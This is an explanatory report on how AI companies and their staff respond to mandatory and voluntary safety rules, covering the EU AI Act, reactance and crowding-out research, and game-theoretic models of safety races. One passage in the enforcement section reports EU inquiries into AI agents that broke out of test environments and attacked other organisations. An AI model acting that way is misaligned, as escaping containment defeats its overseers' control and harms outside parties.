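# How AI developers and their staff respond to mandatory safety rules and to voluntary practices

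## Mandatory rules, voluntary practices and the forms resistance takes

AI safety practices are the steps an organisation takes to find and reduce the harm its AI systems could cause, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, documenting its training data or reporting accidents. Until recently, AI developers could choose whether to take these steps. Governments now require some of them. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and a few US states have passed their own laws. Such laws raise an old worry about regulation, that people who would have done something willingly may do it grudgingly or badly once it is required.

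The risk researcher Seth Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, applied that worry to AI. He distinguished extrinsic measures, which impose constraints or incentives on AI researchers whether or not they agree, from intrinsic measures, which aim to influence what researchers themselves want, for instance through social norms or respected messengers. Most efforts to promote safe AI relied on extrinsic measures. Baum argued that researchers also react to the extrinsic measures imposed on them, and that their reaction can determine whether a measure does any good.

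He said that laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, though the authorities rarely enforce them. But he thought a constitutional amendment against flag burning might lead more people to burn flags, because burning one would become a protest against government repression of speech. Both are legal prohibitions, so compulsion alone cannot explain the difference. Presumably most dog owners already think they ought to clean up, and their neighbours can see whether they do.

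Neither example concerns AI, and the second is a hypothetical that Baum presents as something people sometimes believe. He acknowledged borrowing from fields with a longer record, such as environmental protection, because little research existed on how to promote beneficial AI. The paper offers a question and a plausible mechanism. Psychologists have studied two versions of that mechanism. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that a person feels is under threat, and crowding out is the weakening of a person's own motive under outside reward or control.

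### From free choice to compulsion

A company's own policy is fully voluntary, because the developer chooses to adopt it and may drop it. For example, Meta announced in February 2024 how it would identify and label AI-generated content on its platforms, as its European policy chief recalls in Reinisch (2026), *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

In September 2026 the heads of several American technology companies signed a safety pact with President Trump, which Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts with European law. A company that breaks such a public pledge may damage its reputation, but it pays no fine.

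Professions, employers, conferences, funders and standards can prescribe practices without any legal penalty for ignoring them. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, told authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact in each paper. An author who objects can publish elsewhere, though that would set their career back somewhat.

In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Among other things, it calls for their developers to write and update a safety framework, a document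 setting out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

Statutes with fines are the furthest from voluntary practices. They are imposed rules, meaning that an outside authority sets them and penalises those who fail to meet them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

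The code of practice is hard to place on this range. Signing is optional, but a developer that signs is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act, while one that declines must prove compliance by other means and can expect stricter controls, according to *AI Act* (2025), a note by the law firm UGGC Avocats. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories also expected smaller fines and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

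Companies could refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but signing to avoid closer inspection is less voluntary than Meta's decision to label its images. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, on 1 August 2025, the day before the legal duties that the code helps companies meet took effect. These signatures are therefore poor evidence that developers accept voluntary practices more readily than law, because signing offered an easier way to comply with a law they already faced.

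### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do, and the European Commission describes four levels. At the first level, the Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in surgery. Before putting these systems on the market, providers will have to assess and reduce risks, use good data, keep logs and documentation, and arrange for human oversight. The third level requires disclosure. Chatbot users must be told they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The great majority of systems, such as spam filters, fall into the last level and face no new rules.

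Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which matter most for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If a model may pose "systemic risk" because it is very capable or widely used, its provider must also assess and mitigate that risk. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these duties, can demand documents, evaluate a model, require corrections and issue fines.

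In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act. It postponed the high-risk rules, extended some lighter requirements to mid-sized firms, and strengthened the AI Office's powers. It also added the ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine for breaching that ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the amendments.

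| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions, and duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement against general-purpose model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; end of the extra time for older generative systems to mark their output |
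| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys and lifts |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new high-risk dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear, so companies should not count on another extension.

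Enforcement began only recently. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to act on the answers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could follow that month or in January; the Commission confirmed only that it had asked questions. Companies took almost all of their steps in response to the Act so far while its rules for models were still a proposal or carried no fines.

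### The forms resistance takes

Resistance is conduct meant to prevent, weaken or evade a rule, or to deprive it of effect. The most visible form is lobbying, which can start before a law passes and continue long after. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that major American and European technology firms had pressed the EU to ease the AI Act since its adoption, but it does not name the firms.

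A developer can ask a court to strike a rule down or narrow its reach. The AI Act leaves room for such disputes because it exempts research activities, and the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act extends in these cases, while Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. A developer that argued for the narrower reading in court would be using an ordinary legal right, and might also be resisting the Act.

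Minimal compliance, in which a developer files every document the law demands but changes nothing about how it works, is harder to see. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders which argues that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check those declarations. The signatories, who want stricter enforcement, point to a weakness that developers could exploit but don't name a company that has done so. Still, if nobody can verify a risk assessment, outsiders may be unable to tell a superficial one from a careful one.

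Evasion means arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply. The Act's transitional provisions may allow this. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could rush a product out before December 2027 and then leave the design alone to avoid the rules, but it could also do this for purely commercial reasons.

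A developer can also withhold a product from the territory where the rule applies, release it there late, or move its business elsewhere. Individuals can resign or take a job where the rule does not apply to them.

Lobbying and lawsuits tend to leave a public record, but token paperwork and strategically timed launches mostly do not. Any count of known resistance will therefore overrepresent fights over proposed laws and miss much of the resistance that occurs once a law applies.

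### Telling resistance from objection

A company can criticize a rule without resisting it, as Meta's responses to two codes under the EU's AI Act show. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. Kroet reports that Meta said the code restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong course. A year later Meta signed the code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Even then, Reinisch warned that a growing array of labels would overwhelm users and add regulatory complexity for providers.

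One test is whether the objection names a defect that somebody could repair. Meta's complaint about labels does, but its complaint about innovation, at least in that short form, could be made about almost any rule. A better test is whether the company behaves differently when the content of the rule is different. Meta responded differently to the two codes, which counts against the idea that it rejects everything from the EU. This evidence is weak, though, because Meta had been labelling content for over two years, so the second code probably required fewer changes, and the transparency duties behind it were about to take effect. The most important test is what the company does about the legal duty itself. Refusing the first code did not change Meta's duties under the AI Act. On this record, Meta criticised a rule and turned down an optional aid to compliance. Calling that resistance would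 require evidence that Meta also worked to weaken the duties or met them in form only.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a cleaner case. It signed the safety and security chapter of the first code and kept its distance from the transparency and copyright rules, which it considered harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). A company that objected to regulation as such would hardly have picked the chapter on managing the most serious risks.

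Motives are harder to tell apart when critics and lobbyists want the same thing. Postponing the high-risk rules suited the firms that had pressed for easier terms. Yet Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original August 2026 deadline practically impossible to meet, and the Commission argued that the necessary standards were not ready. The legal commentator Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act overregulates and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic. None of these arguments is resistance, but a company may make them either sincerely or to buy time. Its conduct after the standards arrive will be better evidence of its motives than what it says beforehand.

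### Companies, staff and independent researchers

Baum wrote of AI researchers, AI developers and AI communities more or less interchangeably, and by "developers" he meant people. That did little harm for his purpose, but it is a problem when discussing the AI Act, because the Act's duties and fines for models fall on the provider, which is usually a company.

A company's response to a rule depends on its costs, competitors and legal advice, so it may fight a rule that most of its engineers support or accept one that they find pointless. When a vice-president for public policy announces that Meta will sign a code, the announcement is evidence of Meta's position but almost no evidence of what the people who build its models think. Reactance and crowding out are psychological effects in individuals, so experiments that find them in volunteers or employees cannot be applied directly to corporate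 lobbying.

Staff encounter the rule indirectly, as a form to fill in or a test to run before launch, usually on a manager's instruction. Their ways of resisting differ from their employer's and include doing the task carelessly or quitting. They can also help enforce the law against their employer, for example by reporting securely through the European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act.

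Independent researchers, whether in universities or working alone, mostly face requirements from conferences, journals and funders, because many never put a product on the market and the Act exempts research activities. Their complaints about a mandatory impact statement may be good evidence of how scientists respond to paperwork, but much weaker evidence of how a frontier developer will respond to the threat of losing 3% of its turnover.

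## Why people and companies might resist an imposed rule

Psychologists explain resistance by how compulsion affects a person's feelings and motives, while economists look at how a rule affects a firm's costs and competitive position. Both also give reasons why someone might welcome a rule, and in some situations they predict opposite reactions.

### How reactance works

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out reactance theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on the research since then, divides the process into four steps. A person has a freedom, something threatens or removes it, the person feels an urge to defend it (the reactance), and they try to get it back.

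Suppose a new law requires developers to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. One company's evaluation team already ran such tests when it thought them useful, chose which ones to run, and decided when it had done enough.

*New Directions in Reactance Research* notes that Brehm's theory of reactance concerns specific things people believe they may do, not liberty in general. People must also know they have the freedom and feel able to use it. An engineer who never had any say over testing loses no freedom when a law dictates how it is done. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect reactance from her, even if she thinks the law foolish.

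A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise, which can include attempts at persuasion and favours that create pressure to return them. It need not come from a government, so prescribed practices, such as a conference's demand for an impact statement, can also produce reactance. Legal compulsion is a severe threat, and severe threats generally produce more reactance than mild ones.

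Researchers usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, ran a web experiment with 955 participants and found strong evidence favoring the process the theory describes over its logical alternatives. But they studied advice between individuals, which is very different from a law.

The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do what the rule forbids. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which underage American college students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People may also encourage others to break the rule, become hostile to whoever imposed it, or find the forbidden option more attractive.

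Sometimes people think less of an option because it is required. Mazis (1975) found that people who had to give up their preferred detergent brand rated phosphate-free detergent as less effective than did people who could keep their brand. This reaction may be the most relevant one for AI companies, because an evaluation team can't easily skip a compulsory test, but its members can decide the test is worthless and run it carelessly.

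### Importance, scope and accumulation

Reactance should be stronger when the lost freedom matters more to the person, and Brehm thought this was especially true when nothing else could meet the same need. Taking away a food that someone wants should provoke them more if they have nothing else to eat. An evaluation team might care a great deal about deciding when a model is safe enough to release and very little about the format of its reports, so a rule that takes away the release decision should provoke more reactance than one that sets the format.

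Brehm's theory implies that people will resist rules that take away choices they value, and these aren't necessarily the rules that matter most for safety. A test for biological-weapons risks may matter enormously to the public but restrict nothing that a team wanted to do. A petty rule about which software to use could annoy the team far more. Legislators therefore can't tell from the size of a danger which choices the team values.

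Sharon Brehm and Jack Brehm proposed in 1981 that people feel more reactance when they lose a larger share of their freedoms. If a law takes over one of the ten decisions an evaluation team makes about each test, its members should mind less than a team that loses one of only two. Rosenberg and colleagues found little evidence for this. A 1970 study gave it initial support, a later one didn't, and few researchers have tested it since.

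Brehm also expected people to react to threats that a rule only implies. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, tested this with 99 Duke University students and analysed data from 90 of them. The students came in pairs and expected to write five short essays on public issues. Each was told that the other student would choose the side both would take on the first essay, and then received a note that the experimenter had in fact written. The note always assigned the side the student already favoured.

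In the control group, the note asked whether that side was all right. The remaining students read that the other person had decided. Half of them expected the other person to choose their side for only the first essay, and half expected this for all five. Before the students wrote anything, the experimenters measured their opinions on the first issue again, on a 31-point scale.

Students who were consulted in the note moved 1.37 points further towards the side they already held. Those who expected one decision from above barely moved (0.27 points away from their side), while those who expected five moved 4.17 points away. The last two groups read the same note, so the prospect of further orders seems to have caused the larger shift.

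The students lost enthusiasm for opinions they already held when someone else made those opinions compulsory. If the result carries over to safety rules, a law could provoke resistance from a team that already ran the required test and believed in it. A law that lets the regulator add more tests later could provoke more resistance.

But the finding is not well supported. Brehm and Sensenig had looked for the same effect two years earlier by having people choose between pictures, but expecting further messages made no significant difference. They blamed a weak experimental set-up. Eyres (1974) repeated the essay method, and the main analysis did not support the claim that people move away from the threatening message, or that they move further as the number of implied threats increases.

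People's response to a new rule may also depend on the rules they already live under and those they expect. One effect psychologists have described is a "reactive spiral", in which anger from one threat can make people more sensitive to the next. *The reactive spiral* (2024), an early test of the idea, gave it preliminary support and indicated that the two threats need not be related. However, a writing task that induced reactance did not significantly change what people intended to do after a later restrictive message. It affected their intentions only indirectly, through anger, a greater sense of threat and more negative attitudes.

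Reactance can also weaken as demands accumulate. In the "decoy" effect, people vent their reactance on an earlier message and have less left for the next one. If they repeatedly fail to restore a freedom, they may also give up and stop feeling reactance at all, much as in learned helplessness. An evaluation team facing its sixth reporting duty might be furious, might be calmer because it vented its anger at the fifth, or might have stopped caring long before. The theory is consistent with all three outcomes, so it makes no firm prediction about accumulation until someone specifies when each will occur.

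Managers or regulators could also easily mistake helplessness for acceptance, because a team that feels helpless may stop objecting to the rules.

### When compulsion provokes less

Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, cite research showing stronger reactance just before a restriction begins than after it has taken effect. This may be because people try hardest to restore a freedom when doing so looks difficult but possible. They need little effort if it looks easy, and they make none if it looks hopeless. If so, staff should object most while a law can still be changed. A postponement like the EU's for its high-risk rules could prolong the objections by showing that deadlines can move.

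Schumpe and Leander treat reactance as goal-directed behaviour. People are drawn to a forbidden act because it helps them achieve something, so another way to achieve it should make the act less tempting. If an evaluation team objects to a mandatory test because it wants to release useful models quickly, an early appointment with the regulator might reduce its resistance more than an argument about risk would.

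Letting people choose how to comply can also reduce resistance. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment on cancer prevention in which advice to wear either sunscreen or protective clothing aroused less reactance than advice offering one option. A law could likewise require evidence that a model won't help people make weapons, but let the team choose among several accepted tests. The law would be just as binding, but the team would keep a freedom it cared about.

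People also tend to see a message as more threatening when it comes from someone with power or authority over them, while peers can provoke less reactance. Evaluation researchers may therefore be less opposed to a testing standard written by other evaluation researchers. However, most of the evidence comes from persuasive messages that people were free to ignore. People may react differently to a standard from respected peers once a job or a publication depends on it.

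Making a practice mandatory does not always measurably increase resistance to it. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, mandatory versions of an environmental initiative did not arouse significantly more reactance than the voluntary version.

### Losing the motive to do more

People can also lose interest in doing something well without getting angry. In the early 1970s the psychologist Edward Deci paid some students to solve puzzles that others solved for nothing. After the payments stopped, the paid students tended to spend less of their free time on the puzzles. Deci concluded that the money had changed their reason for solving them. The economist Bruno Frey later extended this idea, known as crowding out, to regulation, arguing that fines and close supervision can also weaken a person's own motive.

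Frey thought that an intervention weakens people's motivation when they feel controlled, but may strengthen that motivation when they see the intervention as support or recognition. The same mandatory test could therefore discourage a team whose regulator treats its members as suspects and encourage a team that has long asked its managers for time to run such tests.

Reactance and crowding out would affect a team's behavior differently. An evaluation team that feels reactance complains, cuts corners on the required test or looks for a way around it. If the rule has instead crowded out the team's own motive, its members may run the required test perfectly but stop trying the odd prompts they used to try because they worried about what the model might do. A regulator who counts completed tests would not notice that this extra testing had stopped.

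A rule can crowd out people's own motivation to work on safety only if they have some. For an engineer who never cared about dangerous capabilities, a law just adds a reason to test for them. The overall effect of a rule therefore depends on how much the people doing the work already cared. A rule might raise standards at a careless company but reduce the extra effort at a careful one, and an average across the two could hide both changes.

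A law can weaken a company's commercial reason for caution, though a company has no inner motives as a person does. A company that tests voluntarily shows customers and recruits that it is more careful than its rivals. Once every company must test, a certificate does little to distinguish any of them, and the company may no longer find it worthwhile to advertise its caution. To outsiders, this would look much like crowding out, even if every employee cared about safety as much as before.

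### Fairness, norms and equal treatment

People obey many laws they did not choose, even when they could break them without being caught. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued that they do so largely because they see the authority as legitimate, and that this depends heavily on whether they think its procedures are fair. People want a chance to be heard, an impartial decision and respectful treatment, and if they get these, they may accept an outcome that goes against them.

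For the mandatory test, Tyler's argument suggests that staff will cooperate more if the regulator consults them on a draft and explains its decisions, even when it rejects most of their suggestions. It also suggests another explanation for the essay experiment, in which students became more committed to their position when their partner's note consulted them but not when it gave them an order. Sensenig and Brehm attribute the difference to lost freedom, but the order was also a rude way to treat a partner. However, they found no significant difference in how much students liked the note's sender, and rudeness can't easily explain why expecting five orders had a stronger effect than expecting one. Still, outside a laboratory it is hard to separate resentment at losing a choice from resentment at not being consulted, because a law that takes away a choice is often also one on which nobody asked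 people's opinion.

Legal scholars such as Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams have proposed that a law can change behaviour by informing people about shared norms. An engineer may think a model needs another month of testing but assume her colleagues would find this excessive. If a law then requires the extra testing, she learns that many people share her concern, and she can cite the law when she raises it. Baum's dog owners, who clean up even though the authorities rarely enforce the law, fit this explanation well.

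People will treat a law as evidence of their profession's views only if they believe it reflects the views of a group they respect. Engineers who think that legislators misunderstood the technology, or that a competitor wrote the text, will learn nothing from it about what their profession thinks. A law can even make the conduct it prohibits seem common. If the government bans the release of untested models, some developers may infer that their rivals have been releasing them.

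Companies have their own reason to accept a rule, because it binds their rivals too. A developer might want to spend longer on testing but fear that a less careful company would reach the market first. Game theory can describe this reason precisely without assumptions about anyone's feelings.

### A race in which safety costs time

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing towards a valuable AI system. In every round, each developer acts either safely, at a cost of *c* and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a higher speed, *s*.

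In each round, the developers share a benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. The first to complete *W* steps wins a much larger prize, *B*, and developers who finish together split it. With probability *p*, an unsafe developer suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

Han and colleagues mostly use *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. Two safe developers then each earn an average of 51 per round, which is half of the prize spread over 100 rounds (50), plus half of the round's benefit (2), minus the cost of safety (1). Two unsafe developers would each earn 77 if nothing went wrong, because they finish sooner and pay no safety cost. Their expected payoff is therefore 77 × (1 − *p*). The table gives payoffs from the same formulas at three levels of risk.

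| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

At a 60% risk, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by being unsafe, whether the other is safe (61.0 against 51) or unsafe (30.8 against 0.6), yet both would be better off if both were safe. An effective penalty for unsafe development therefore helps them, and a developer that understood its own interests would want the rule as long as its rival had to obey it too.

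At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. A penalty that forces both to be safe cuts their payoffs from 61.6 to 51. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. At a 90% risk, safe development tends to win without any penalty. With these parameters, a rule is needed only when the risk is between about 33% and 78%, where two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones but unsafe development still tends to win.

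A regulator who knew the risk could limit penalties for unsafe development to that range. But regulators often can't estimate the danger of a new technology until people use it widely, and by then it may be too late to control. If they punish all unsafe development regardless of risk, they solve the dilemma when the risk is 60% but cause waste when it is 20%.

Han and colleagues propose that developers choose beforehand whether to commit to safety. A commitment takes effect only if both sides make it. A developer that commits and then acts unsafely faces a sanction that slows it down. A developer that refuses to commit may take risks without punishment.

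The simulation has a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs, tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally try another strategy at random. Some never commit to acting safely, and some commit but cheat. Others commit, act safely with partners who have also committed, punish cheats, and act unsafely towards anyone who refuses to commit.

At a 60% risk, if a developer refuses to commit, such a rival acts unsafely too, and both earn 30.8. Two committed developers earn 51 each, minus a small cost for committing, so commitment spreads. At a 20% risk, two developers who refuse earn 61.6 each, so refusal spreads and nobody punishes it. The option to commit therefore produces safe behaviour where the dilemma exists and still allows risk-taking where it benefits the developers. Han and colleagues get similar results whether the partner or an outside institution imposes the sanction.

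Developers in this model commit voluntarily, but they face a penalty if they later drop the commitment. Some cheats survive if punishing them slows the punisher as much as it slows them. The model therefore doesn't support pledges without sanctions, such as the American companies' pact with President Trump. It doesn't describe the EU's code of practice either, because companies that decline to sign the code are still subject to the AI Act.

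The conclusion about over-regulation also depends on who bears the harm. In these payoffs, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's gains but does not harm the public. Suppose outsiders also lost 70% as much as the developer. At a 20% risk, the value of unsafe development, less the harm to outsiders, would fall from 61.6 to about 50.8 per developer, just below the 51 that safe development yields. The catastrophes that frontier safety rules address could harm outsiders far more, and the range in which a general mandate is wasteful would then shrink or vanish.

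Even with that flaw, the model shows how a company could oppose a mandate without objecting to compulsion itself. A developer that puts the risk at 20% will consider the rule a waste of money, while one that puts it at 60% should want it. A kinder tone or a choice of compliance methods would not settle their disagreement about the danger.

### Who in the supply chain has to comply

Han's developers are rivals doing the same job, but many AI products pass through two companies that depend on each other. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm adapts it for a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

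First the regulator announces the minimums. The firms then agree how to share the revenue, the developer builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist either leaves it there or improves it. In the simplest version of the game, safer products earn more, and each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. If *x* is the developer's contribution, *y* is the safety of the finished product, and the two split revenue equally, their payoffs in the basic numerical example are:

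- developer: *y*/2 − *x*²
- specialist: *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)²

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's total safety is then 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist alone to ensure a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The rule lets the developer contribute nothing to safety. Before the rule, if the developer had done that, the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the developer's share of the revenue would have fallen. Under the rule, the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.49 by itself or leave the market, and it still makes a tiny profit by complying. The developer's payoff rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

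| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A weaker rule can lower safety by more than 0.01. If the firms split the revenue equally, the developer prefers to contribute nothing whenever the specialist's minimum is above 0.375. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore lower safety from 0.50 to 0.38, a drop of almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one of 0.50 or above can't make the product less safe than it was. Laufer and colleagues prove that some range of minimums reduces safety in every game of this simple kind in which both firms get a share of the revenue. In their own worked example, the firms also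 renegotiate their shares after the 0.49 rule is introduced. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and the specialist's payoff drops to zero, but final safety is again 0.49.

If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and both firms earn 0.25, more than they earned without any rule. They could not have reached this outcome through an informal agreement. Once the developer had built its model to 0.5, the specialist would earn the most by adding only 0.25, which would give the specialist 0.3125 and the developer 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it won't invest the extra amount unless something binds the specialist. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, and suggest that this may explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

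Under the model, companies also have a motive to resist some rules and not others. Large model developers may gain from rules that fall only on the firms using their models, so they might praise rules on uses while opposing rules on models. Specialist firms should prefer rules that fall only on the model developers. The EU's AI Act places duties on both groups, though the duties for high-risk uses start later.

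Both models leave out much of what companies do about rules, such as lobbying, suing and filing misleading paperwork. Laufer and colleagues assume that the regulator can measure safety as a number and punish any shortfall strictly, and their simplest game also assumes that customers pay more for safer products. By contrast, Han and colleagues assume that safety slows a developer down and makes it lose the prize. A company will see a rule as help or as a burden depending on which market assumption is closer to the truth for the practice the rule requires. Testing that prevents embarrassing failures in a medical product may pay for itself, while a test for biological-weapons risks probably won't attract many customers.

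### Where the predictions differ

A company that already runs the mandatory test should support the law if incentives drive its conduct, because complying requires little extra work and the law takes an advantage away from less careful rivals. In the race at a 60% risk, a safe developer earns 0.6 against an unsafe rival and 51 when a rule makes both safe. Reactance theory and crowding out suggest that members of the company's evaluation team might still resent the order or stop doing more than it requires. The company could therefore lobby for a law that its own engineers come to dislike. The company's response is harder to separate from individual reactions where a founder makes the decisions personally, because his own reactance could affect the company's conduct.

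Extending a rule to competitors is more revealing because the race model and reactance predict different responses. In the race model, it should turn some corporate opponents into supporters, since the rule no longer puts them at a disadvantage. But the rule still restricts each person's own freedom as much as before, so reactance should not fall. It might even rise, since Rosenberg and colleagues report that people can feel reactance on behalf of others. If staff nevertheless became more willing to comply once rivals had to, that would suggest they care about fairness or worry about their employer's prospects.

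The reverse experiment would keep the cost of a rule fixed and vary how much choice it leaves. A regulator could require some developers to use one particular safety test and let others choose between that test and several that are no cheaper. A company that looked only at costs would respond the same way to both versions. If the staff who had a choice were less angry and worked more carefully than those who had none, that would support reactance theory.

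Duplicated rules offer a similar comparison. If a second regulator asks for a copy of a report that the team has already written, complying adds almost no cost, so a company concerned with cost should have little objection. In a reactive spiral, the second request would make the staff angrier. In practice, though, duplicate rules rarely require the same format, so most of them add some cost.

Reactance should fade after a rule takes effect. Lobbying by a purely calculating company should fade too, because it then has less chance of changing the outcome, so timing is not a promising way to tell reactance from calculation.

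Repealing a law would separate the theories better. After repeal, a team should return to roughly its old level of testing if the law had only changed incentives, but fall below that level if the law had crowded out the team's own motive to test. Researchers can seldom arrange a repeal, but they could follow evaluation teams from before a test becomes compulsory and count the tests the teams run that nobody requires. A decline would suggest crowding out, unless the new paperwork had used up the teams' time. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare them with teams whose workload grew just as much because they had chosen to take on more testing.

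## Experiments on rules, choice and compliance

Most experiments on reactance change the wording of a message and measure how readers feel about it. For example, one person reads that they "must" drink less alcohol, another reads that they "could" consider it, and both then report their anger and their thoughts. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 146 effect sizes from 33 studies. Forceful wording was correlated with more reactance (0.20), anger (0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17).

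A correlation of 0.20 means the wording accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's reactance. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the forceful version will feel more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of the mild version about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

Forceful wording probably has an even smaller effect on what people later believe or do. Angrier readers were less persuaded (a correlation of −0.23). If forceful wording reduced persuasion only by making people angry, its correlation with persuasion would be about −0.05, and a reader of the mild version would be more persuaded than a reader of the forceful version only about 53% of the time.

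Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. Their results were also broadly in line with the theory, but varied a lot between studies. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was fairly weak, and that the number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

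Most of these messages were about health, and participants could ignore them, whereas a testing law would bind an evaluation team however it was worded. Ma and colleagues also left out studies of behaviour that benefits other people, such as organ donation. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities mainly protects strangers, so it is arguably closer to organ donation than to giving up smoking. The meta-analyses may help a regulator phrase its guidance, but they are little help in deciding whether to make a test compulsory.

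### Certain and uncertain restrictions

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that people resist a restriction while it might still not take effect, but rationalise it once it is certain, meaning that they persuade themselves to like it.

In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A second group read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. A control group read nothing more.

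Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the control group did. Those who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Only students who drove often showed these effects, with standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40.

In the second experiment, 258 American adults read about a ban on phoning while driving, half of them about a ban in the United States and half about one in India. The Indian version was included because people might simply assume that a law is good if it is certain to pass, which they could do for any country. Only the American ban changed how much participants valued using a phone at the wheel. They valued it less if the ban was certain to pass and more if officials might still reject it, even when the chance of rejection was quite small.

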